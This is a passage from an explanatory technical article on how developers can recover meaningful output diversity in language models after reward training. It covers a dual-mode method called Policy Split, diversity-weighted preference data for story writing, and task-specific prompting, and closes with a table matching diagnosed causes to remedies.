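Some developers need a reliable default for most users and more varied outputs for a few. Yao and colleagues' method, Policy Split, trains one model to behave differently depending on an instruction placed before the conversation. In the normal mode, the model trains on correctness alone. When the instruction selects "High Entropy" mode, training adds a bonus for uncertain outputs and for outputs that are unlikely in the normal mode. The algorithm limits this bonus so it can't turn a penalty into a reward. Training for each mode also uses the other's samples.

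For the 8-billion-parameter model, the normal mode reached an average accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 74.3% for GRPO. The exploratory mode scored 71.5%, and on competition mathematics (AIME) it was six points behind the normal mode. This lower accuracy affects only users who choose the exploratory mode. The two modes weren't completely separated, because entropy rose in the normal mode too, from 0.45 bits before training to 0.70.

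The researchers trained the model only on mathematics, then had it write stories. GPT-5 acted as judge, with scores scaled to 100.

| Model | Variety of wording across 8 stories | Originality | Narrative flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.3 | 48.6 | 69.8 |
| Policy Split, normal mode | 61.7 | 48.5 | 68.1 |
| Policy Split, exploratory mode | 65.3 | 55.3 | 70.5 |

The exploratory stories were more original in the judge's view and no less readable. The training was necessary, since the instruction alone barely changed the original model's outputs. But the only measure that compares different stories counts shared word sequences, so it can't show whether the plots differ.

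### Preference data for writing

For stories, a developer can also change which examples the model learns to prefer. Ordinary preference training teaches a model to favour the higher-rated story in each pair. If lighthouse stories usually rate slightly higher, the model learns to write them. The developer could instead give more weight to stories that meet a quality standard and differ from the others for the same prompt. A shipwreck story rated 8.3 might then count for more than a fourth lighthouse story rated 8.5.

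Jain and colleagues class *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) and *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung and colleagues, 2025) among methods that change the preference data or the training objective to preserve variety. They observe that such methods often increase token entropy or the distance between embeddings, but that these measures may not capture differences a user would care about.

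The ICML workshop paper supports this caution, since it found that emotional arcs and openings became less varied even in models trained to preserve diversity. A developer who uses this approach should therefore choose training examples by the features that readers want to vary, and check the results with different people or a different measure.

### Asking for the right kind of variety

Developers can also change the prompt instead of the model's weights. One existing method asks for several different responses at once, and another asks for a new response while keeping the earlier ones in the conversation. Both usually ask only for something "different" or "diverse", which a model can satisfy by changing only the wording.

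Jain and colleagues make these instructions specific to the task. The system sorts the prompt into one of their eight categories, then adds that category's definition of a meaningful difference. For a mathematics problem, the instructions include a request for another strategy and a reminder that there is only one correct answer.

They report that this increased meaningful variety where a task calls for it and kept responses similar elsewhere. In one illustration, they asked three models for a metaphor about time and plotted the responses' embeddings in two dimensions. With task-specific instructions, the responses covered an area 1.6 times as large for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.7 times for GPT-4o and 3.5 times for Claude 4 Sonnet. The models also stopped defaulting to river metaphors, which is more convincing evidence because a single odd response can greatly enlarge the area.

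This approach takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so it makes sense to try it before retraining. It also helps diagnose the loss of variety. If a model writes good shipwreck stories on request, training changed its default but left the ability intact. If it can't write them even with a clear instruction, a better prompt is unlikely to help.

The main drawbacks are the compute needed for the extra responses and errors in sorting prompts, which small models often make. A person who sends a single short request also won't benefit unless the system generates several candidates and picks one at random. Always picking the candidate with the highest reward may bring back the original sameness.

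### From diagnosis to action

More than one row of this table can apply to the same model, so an evaluator should read all of them before choosing a remedy. The evidence for most of these remedies comes from the researchers who proposed them. A developer should therefore test the chosen remedy against a simple alternative, such as an earlier checkpoint or a different temperature, and measure variety only among acceptable outputs.

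| What the evaluator finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Only wrong or unusable outputs disappeared, or each user needs just one good output and nobody is harmed when many users get the same one | Change nothing |
| Individual outputs read worse | Correct the reward or return to an earlier checkpoint; adding variety won't repair the text |
| Good alternatives come back when the prompt asks for them | Use task-specific instructions and leave the weights alone |
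| The variety disappeared before reward training began | Change the data or method of the stage that removed it, or start reward training from an earlier checkpoint; change the reward only if the model still samples the missing answers |
| The reward model gives equally good outputs different scores | Correct the reward, or treat all outputs above a quality threshold as equal; raise β only if the extra errors are tolerable |
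| Good outputs earn equal rewards, but common ones gained on rare ones during training | Stop earlier or try differential smoothing; try inverse probability scaling if a program can tell which outcomes are the same |
| The mix of good outputs hasn't changed, but users need a more even one | Use MARA to raise the reward of rare good outputs |
| Stories are good individually but share a plot | Give more weight to good, unusual stories in the preference data, and have people compare the plots |
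| Wrong answers are scattered, and users want one reliable answer | Lower the sampling temperature, or use H-DPO with α slightly below 1 |
| Most users need accuracy, and some need exploration | Offer a separate exploratory mode, and measure accuracy in both |
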